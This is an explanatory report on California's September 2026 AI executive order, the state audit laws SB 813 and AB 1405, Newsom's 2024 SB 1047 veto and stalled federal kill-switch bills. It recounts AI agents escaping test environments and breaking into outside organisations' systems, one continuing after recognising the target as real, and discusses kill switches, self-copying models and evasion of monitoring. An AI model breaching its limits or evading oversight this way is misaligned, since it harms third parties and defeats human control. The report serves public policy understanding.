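# Newsom's September 2026 AI order, the 2028 presidential race and the deadlock in Washington

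## The events and terms behind the order

On 18 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, issued an executive order on the oversight of artificial intelligence. According to the announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the order aimed to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and make progress towards a "kill switch" for AI. An executive order instructs the agencies that a governor commands, but does not bind private companies as a statute would. This one only sought recommendations by 16 November. CBS News's *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that it did not yet require a shutoff. California's AI policy still carries unusual weight because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models set off the September alarm, have their headquarters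 in San Francisco. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models.

Newsom, a Democrat, took office in January 2019. California limits governors to two terms, and his second ends in early January 2027. He presented his final state budget in May 2026, according to StateScoop's report on an earlier AI order of his, *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption* (2026). September was his last month for signing or vetoing the regular session's bills. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly calls it the last month of his tenure.

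The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, but not the presidency. The presidential race starts almost immediately afterwards. Candidates usually declare during the following year, the parties choose their nominees through state primaries and caucuses from early 2028, and the country votes on 7 November 2028. Newsom's order therefore came six and a half weeks before the midterms, about fifteen weeks before he leaves office, and more than a year before the first Democratic primary. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called him a likely presidential contender. "Contender" here means any politician widely expected to seek the 2028 Democratic nomination, declared or not.

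### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a new release can push an older model out of the category. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. The incidents of summer 2026 alarmed people in a way that chatbots' wrong answers had not, because an agent acts by itself rather than leaving a person to act on its answer.

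A kill switch is a way to shut down an AI model in an emergency. Kuang describes a requirement that developers include one, so the company would hold the switch. A switch held by the state would be a different proposal, with different legal and technical problems. Either kind would work only on copies running on machines its holder can control, so it could not shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

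In an outside audit, people who do not work for an AI developer examine its models or safety practices, so the public does not have to rely on the company's own claims. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that recognise two kinds of outside reviewer in California law. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Under AB 1405, the state keeps a registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law.

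Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable successors with little or no human input. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress can compound. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's pursuit of it, described the hope that such systems might find breakthroughs in alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions and values, and the fear that alignment might not keep pace with everything else that was accelerating. People in the industry also use the term loosely for what is already happening, with AI doing a growing part of the work of building AI under human direction. The warnings of September 2026 mix the two senses.

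Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override a California statute by passing its own. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no AI safety law, and much of the argument in Washington was over whether a federal law should leave state rules in force.

### The agent incidents of the summer

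On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a digital repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*) where developers share models and datasets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the breach "a significant security incident".

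Anthropic then searched its own records and published the results on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, the access included a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by publication, and neither had noticed anything.

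These were loss-of-control incidents as the Californian debate uses the term, meaning events in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set. But they were not equally strong evidence of danger. OpenAI's models had broken through the barrier around them. Anthropic's had an open internet connection that neither the company nor its testing partner knew about, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore classed its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reading is convenient for the company, and one detail in its own account counts against it. The oldest of the three models involved continued its attack even after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, while the newest stopped at that point.

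Talk of slowing down began in these same weeks, well before the resignation that made it famous. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The next day Altman spoke of a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that every company might prefer a general slowdown, but any company that slows alone lets its rivals get ahead.

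Some labs slowed down anyway. In August OpenAI held back its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" risk threshold in its safety policy (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September Anthropic had paused part of its training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

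### From 8 to 18 September

Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage in building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text. He had moved to Anthropic only in May, according to Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*. Neither company, he wrote, was acting responsibly: they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. (The copy of the post that Beeton reproduces carries a time of 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, evidently universal time. It was still the 8th in the United States, and the Associated Press dates it to the Tuesday.)

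Coxon was giving one insider's judgement of his employers' priorities, and he disclosed no new incident. His judgement carried weight for two reasons. He told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, which weakens the usual suspicion that people talk about all-powerful AI to raise the value of AI companies. People still at the company also agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

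The post spread widely. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported over 115 million views on 9 September, and the counter stood at 176 million when Beeton's article appeared on 24 November. One user can produce several views, so the number of readers was probably much lower than any of these figures.

Politicians responded within hours. Michael Adams, another X user, posted a tally about 23 hours after Coxon's announcement. By his count, at least 22 elected officials had replied directly with calls for legislation: two governors, seven senators and thirteen members of the House, all but three of them Democrats. Later accounts repeat this figure, which comes from one person's running count rather than a survey. The three others may not all be Republicans, since Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an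 independent, also took Coxon's side that Wednesday and promised a bill to pause AI development. Several contenders for 2028 were among those who responded.

On 9 September, fourteen minutes after Adams's tally went up, Newsom posted that he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The same day, according to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a test.

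On Friday 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Slashdot summarised the story in *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his essay the next day. His website dates it only to September 2026, but Murphy (2026) covered it on Saturday the 12th in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

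In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI companies have to make their models more capable at a slower rate. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. That group did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable one, no better aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He has an unusually good view of the technology, but he offered no calculation to support this forecast.

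He also answered the objection that people had called for a pause in 2023 and nothing terrible had followed. He argued that a pause then would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, he said, so an extra year or two could go into fixing them. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take adequate time to make each model safe and that outsiders should confirm they had, not that training should halt.

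The plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which in practice means offices, badges and company laptops. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on plainly dangerous uses to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. The second step needs the government's help because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for it.

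Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon in an interview with Oreskovic for *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar commitments.

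When the order appeared, the firm part of the pledges was access for evaluators. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had committed to a particular rate of progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on 17 September, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI went further after the order. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, over safety concerns. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent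 full recursive self-improvement.

President Donald Trump dismissed the safety warnings that month as a "hoax" and offered no prospect of federal rules. On Thursday 17 September, Newsom told Politico that he might call a special session, in which California's Legislature meets on a subject the governor sets. He issued the order that Friday morning, ten days after Coxon's post. The next week, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced the people who would help carry it out.

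### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models gained access to Hugging Face's live systems |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents affecting three organisations |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | At least 22 elected officials have answered Coxon; Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405; Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
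| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman matches the pledge on evaluators |
| 17 September | Newsom raises the possibility of a special session |
| 18 September | Newsom issues the order |
| 23 September | Newsom names the experts |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
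| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 16 November | Deadline for the recommendations under the order |
| 18 November | California publishes the recommendations (the November report) |
| Early January 2027 | Newsom's term ends |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin |

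## What the order did, and how it departed from Newsom's 2024 veto

*Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) has a long preamble on California's record and the summer's incidents, followed by three instructions to state agencies. Nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom told the agencies to carry out both laws sooner than the Legislature required. He also asked for advice on what further laws California should pass.

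The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology, purchasing and personnel departments, must do most of the work. The advice was due on 16 November 2026, 59 days after Newsom signed the order. In preparing it, the agency had to consult national experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which manages the state's disaster response and receives safety reports from AI companies. By 1 May 2027 the agency must finish the rules under which outside bodies can apply to become independent verification organizations. By 1 December 2027 it must have the registry of AI auditors ready and start registering them.

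### The advice Newsom asked for

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires those reports. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also send the emergency office summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally, and report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

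SB 53 relies on disclosure. It bars companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone outside a company to check what it files. Newsom therefore asked the agency to assess requiring independent verification organizations to check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The wording lets the verifying organization decide which standards are adequate, so the state would approve the verifiers but not write the standards.

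He also asked about requiring every large frontier developer to host designated verification organizations in its labs for periodic audits and evaluations. Amodei and Altman had offered outside evaluators similar access six days before the order. A company that makes such a pledge can withdraw it and chooses its own evaluators, whereas a statute like the one Newsom asked about would bind the company and limit its choice to organizations the state had approved.

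Newsom also asked for advice on requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organization confirming on an ongoing basis that it works. The order does not define the switch or specify whether the company or the state would control it. Five days later, Newsom said the proposal would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff, which suggests that the companies would control it.

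Newsom's remaining request was to broaden the definition of incidents that companies must report so that it covers a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent breach of Hugging Face and the intrusions by Claude models. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The recent incidents injured nobody, so they probably fell outside that category. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not arise in a test meant to provoke it. This is the easiest of the four changes to make because it requires amending one definition and relies on an office that already exists, whereas the other three depend on verification organizations that California has yet to designate.

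That dependence explains why Newsom combined the early deadlines and the requests for advice in one order. A law requiring auditors inside AI labs would have no effect until the state had approved auditors, and under SB 813's timetable the rules for approving them might not have existed until January 2028.

### What a governor can do alone

Newsom could shorten the timetable without the Legislature because the dates in the two laws are deadlines. SB 813 requires the agency to act on or before 1 January 2028, so an instruction to finish eight months earlier does not contradict it. AB 1405 sets a deadline of 1 January 2029 for the registry, which Newsom brought forward by thirteen months.

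Newsom cannot use an order to change what a law requires of private people. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering, and the order does not change that date. Registration will therefore be open but voluntary for the thirteen months before then. Auditors who register during that time will have to meet the law's independence standards, while unregistered competitors can sell the same audits without meeting them.

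California's governors gain stronger powers when they proclaim an emergency. They can then suspend some statutes and issue orders that bind the public, as Newsom did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but he did not proclaim an emergency over AI. He could also use the state's purchasing power. In March, his *Executive Order N-5-26* (Governor of California, 2026) had directed his administration to make the state's buying and use of AI protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. A similar instruction in September might have made a tested shutoff a condition of selling AI to the state, but Newsom did not try this. Such a condition would have applied directly to companies, though only to those that wanted the state's business.

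The order also provides no funding. AB 1405 pays for its registry through fees on auditors, which the agency can spend only after the Legislature appropriates them. The order ends with a standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the state, so no company or citizen can sue the agency for disobeying the governor if it misses the May deadline.

Of everything Newsom ordered on 18 September, only the advice was due while he was still in office. Both accelerated deadlines fall after he leaves. An executive order stays in force when a governor departs, but the next governor can rescind it with a signature, and the later dates in the statutes would then apply again.

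### SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813 creates a state designation for organisations that assess AI risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing methods to measure them. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization, for instance over a misleading application or a lapse in cybersecurity.

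The company under assessment may pay the assessor at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the most obvious kind of bribery, but an assessor who wants the same client to return next year still faces commercial pressure, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The agency will have to address that pressure in its conflict-of-interest criteria, most of which the statute leaves open.

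SB 813 expressly does not require developers to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore wrong on the central point. A voluntary audit can still help a company that is sued over harm from an AI system, because the court can consider that the audit met a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not settle the case.

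An earlier draft, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have given the state a larger role by creating an AI standards and safety commission. The commission would have published minimum standards for complying with California law and stricter ones for systems that went substantially beyond the law's requirements. The enacted law has no commission. The Government Operations Agency vets the verifiers and convenes standards working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

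BSA, a trade association of software companies, still objected. It argued in August that lawmakers should decide whether and where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern the organisations that perform it. It also complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The order kept the sequence BSA disliked, with work on rules for verifiers starting while the state was still studying whether to make anyone hire them. There is a practical case for that sequence, since a mandate without competent verifiers leads to either delay or worthless certificates. The complaint about qualifications is harder to dismiss, and the order makes it more pressing. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the order leaves the agency four months under the law, instead of twelve, to turn phrases such as "sufficient technical expertise" into usable criteria.

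AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone who, on behalf of a third party, audits the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying a fee and supplying information, including the California laws it audits under and a standard operating procedure. The agency then publishes the entry with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Unlike designation under SB 813, registration does not involve a judgement of competence.

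Registered auditors must follow rules much like those for accountants. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the same area at the client within the previous twelve months. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access, and the auditor must keep the supporting records for ten years. If an auditor breaks these rules, the agency must give notice and a chance to fix the problem before it can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting most of these rules.

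The auditor's report goes to the client. AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it, nor does it require AI developers to commission one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills, objecting that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Neither law began as a response to the September alarm. The Senate gave SB 813 final approval on 30 August, 37 to 0, more than a week before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The bill reached Newsom at 4 p.m. on 8 September, the day of Coxon's post, and he signed it the next day, though the alarm may have hastened his signature.

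### The kill switch on the day after signing

On Saturday 19 September, an AI company could still lawfully train, release and operate a frontier model with no emergency shutoff, as it could on Thursday. The order had not required it to file a form or admit an inspector, and its duties under SB 53 were unchanged. Any requirement to build a shutoff would take several more steps.

The agency first had to decide whether a kill switch was feasible and would work, and send its view to the governor's office in the November report. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, and a governor, probably no longer Newsom, would have to sign it. A law from an ordinary session normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually bind companies from 2028. A special session could shorten the wait. Even then, nobody could verify the switch as planned in the order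 until the agency had designated a verification organization.

Press accounts differed on how much Newsom had done. Wright (2026), in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, accurately used the verb "consider". The summary above Kuang's article said Newsom had ordered agencies to develop safety regulations, but her first sentence correctly called them recommendations. Rijo (2026), in *Newsom sets November 16 deadline to study frontier AI kill switch*, asked whether an order "with no legal force" could change what labs build. The order has no legal force over the labs, though agencies must meet its deadlines. It might still influence the labs, since a company that expects a law may prepare for it, but Newsom did not give them a definition to build to.

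Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, warned that such a shutoff switch might not be technically possible. A company that runs a model on its own or rented servers can already cut off access or power. The hard case, and the one people most fear, is a model that has copied itself onto machines the company does not know about. A switch also works only if someone notices in time that the model has gone wrong. Between Anthropic's first incidents in April and its search of the records in July, a switch would not have helped, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. Outside evaluation and better monitoring are more useful against failures of that kind.

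The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also treated the order as a beginning. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed it as a way for California to lead a dialogue about the risks that worry its residents.

### Newsom's record before the order

Newsom's first executive order on AI, N-12-23 of 6 September 2023, dealt mainly with the government's own use of the technology. *Executive Order N-5-26*, by the law firm Akin Gump, says he told state agencies to develop guidelines for a "safe and responsible innovation ecosystem". Purchasing guidelines, staff training and pilot projects followed. Agencies also had to examine risks to communities and state workers. The order placed no safety duties on the companies that build AI models.

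SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, and the Legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, as well as some costly modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a written safety protocol and build in a way for the company itself to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. Wiener's amendments had limited the requirement to those copies, since open-source developers feared having to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model.

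From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill required them to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

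Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of its scope. He wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. According to Xinhua, he also objected that the bill applied stringent standards without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. He accepted that California might need to regulate AI alone if Congress did not act, provided that the state relied on evidence.

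Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of powerful companies and pointed out that it left them without binding rules while Congress was paralysed. Newsom turned to a group of academic experts, who published their report on frontier AI in June 2025. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, drew on that report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law kept the vetoed bill's incident reports and public safety frameworks but dropped its shutdown requirement. A draft of SB 53 also required outside audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

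| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The order of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of coverage | Training cost and computing power | Computing power, with extra duties for companies above a revenue threshold | Uses SB 53's categories |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No duty | Seeks advice on requiring a kill switch |
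| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty | Seeks advice on verifiers in labs and checks on companies' filings |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Seeks advice on a wider definition |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | Not among the four requests |

### Whether the order reverses the veto

Kuang called the order a "change of tune" because it takes up measures from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The table supports her description. A shutdown capability and outside audits were two of the bill's heaviest requirements. SB 53 left both out, and Newsom then put them back on the agenda.

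Newsom's own account is different. The preamble goes from the 2023 order to the experts of 2024, their report and SB 53 without mentioning the veto, and so presents the state as having gathered evidence and built on it. This account has some merit. Newsom could veto a bill for running ahead of the evidence and later support parts of it without contradicting himself. In 2024 he had asked for evidence, and by September 2026 he could point to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. He had also said California might need to go alone if Congress didn't act, and it had not. And he asked whether the new measures would be feasible and effective before proposing any of them.

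His objection to rules based on size fits this account much less well. The duties raised in the order would apply to "large frontier developers" and "frontier models", terms that SB 53 defines by revenue and computing power. A dangerous model that a small company trained cheaply would not be covered, just as it would not have been under SB 1047. Newsom had already accepted a size threshold when he signed SB 53, but that law mostly required disclosure. The duties now under consideration are much heavier and would fall on the same group of companies, which is close to what he vetoed.

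The summer's incidents also count against Newsom's argument about high-risk settings. The models that attacked Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure were being tested, not running a hospital or a power grid, so a law that applied only to risky uses by customers would not have covered them. SB 1047 would have applied from before training began. On this point the incidents support Wiener's design over Newsom's criticism of it, and the proposal to put verifiers inside the labs is a concession to that effect.

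SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the incidents. Its shutdown requirement would have helped only if someone had detected the problem in time. A yearly audit might have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, or might have missed it because of timing. But if Newsom had signed the bill, companies would have had to maintain a shutdown capability since January 2025 and undergo audits since January 2026. The state could then have studied how these measures worked in practice, instead of asking in September 2026 whether they could work.

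OpenAI, which had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, arguing that such rules belonged in federal law, had also shifted its position. According to Xinhua, in September 2026 it supported SB 813 and AB 1405 and called on Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Rules based on what a model can do, rather than what it cost, would address Newsom's complaint about size better than anything in his own order. They would also be harder to administer, because someone has to measure a model's capabilities before the law can apply, and under SB 813 California was only beginning to decide who was competent to do that.

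Kuang's phrase fairly describes what Newsom was willing to consider. He now had the evidence he had demanded in 2024, and he dropped his objection to size thresholds without explaining why. But the legal effect of the veto did not change. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, and after the order there was still no California law requiring this.

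## Why Congress passed no AI safety law before the midterms

On 16 September 2026, two days before Newsom signed the order, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the US Senate to require a kill switch for advanced AI nationwide. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, blocked the attempt that evening by objecting. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called it Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

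Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House, where the full chamber votes, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. These bills had already got past committee, where most bills stall.

### The main bills

Kennedy's bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, was the narrowest. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, and would make the developer responsible for using it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy feared that recursive self-improvement could, in the worst case, put a model beyond effective human control. The newspaper's account of his speech mentions no agency that would test the switch or punish a company for not having one. Newsom's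 order at least raised the question of who should verify that a switch worked.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a tougher version in the House, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to take emergency action, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page written with the advocacy group ControlAI, adds that developers would have to report serious safety incidents and submit systems for testing before deployment.

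Under both bills the company would operate the switch, but the bills differ over who could decide to use it. Kennedy left that decision to the developer, which has a reason to wait because it loses revenue every hour its model is down. Lieu and Moran would let a cabinet department force the company to use the switch, which deals with that problem but gives the executive branch a power over private companies that it could misuse. In a release from Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network also made a business case for the bill, arguing that developers able to shut down their agents would ship products faster and win customers. If he is right, the requirement would cost companies little, but they would also have good reason to build the switch without it, so his argument does not show that a law is needed.

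Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored S. 2938, which would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted a more formal process. In mid-September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and arguing that industry-led evaluations were "not enough", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

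Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further and announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 4 September 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Enforcing such a ban would require recognising a superintelligent system before a company finished building it, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Lawmakers could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, but that limit would also catch systems that are not superintelligent.

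The FRONTIER Act was the most detailed of the bills and the only one that would have required outside auditors. It had six sponsors, three from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Large frontier developers would have had to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 already required in California. They would also have had to issue transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The audit requirement in this July bill went further than California law did in September.

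The Commerce Department would be in charge, and its secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan defended the choice of Commerce, arguing that the public could see the work if that department did it, but not if the national security agencies did.

In exchange for these duties, the bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Policy Gradients, which admired the bill and is published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the effect more narrowly, as overriding new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models while mostly leaving states their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Even on that reading, the bill covered most of the subjects on which Newsom was about to seek advice. If Congress had passed the July version, California might have been unable to enact the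 audit and reporting rules that the order was meant to prepare.

That trade divided people who wanted federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act, the nearly 300-page draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, to be the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law.

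| Bill | Main sponsors | Core requirement | Progress before the midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Kill switch, used by the company | Paul blocked fast passage on 16 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Shutdown capability; Homeland Security can order its use | No House floor vote |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote and did not get one |
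| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No one may build superintelligence | No vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published frameworks and outside audits, under the Commerce Department | No House floor vote |

### Where Kennedy's bill stopped

A senator's bill normally goes to a committee after it is introduced. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. Kennedy's bill skipped this stage. Stanciuc (2026) reported Kennedy's plan on Tuesday in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, and on Wednesday Kennedy asked the full Senate to pass the bill.

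The majority leader controls when a bill that has left committee gets time on the Senate floor. Final passage takes only a simple majority, but a bill usually needs 60 votes because senators can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 vote to end it. The Republican majority was well short of 60, so a kill switch law would have needed votes from Democrats as well as from most of Kennedy's fellow Republicans.

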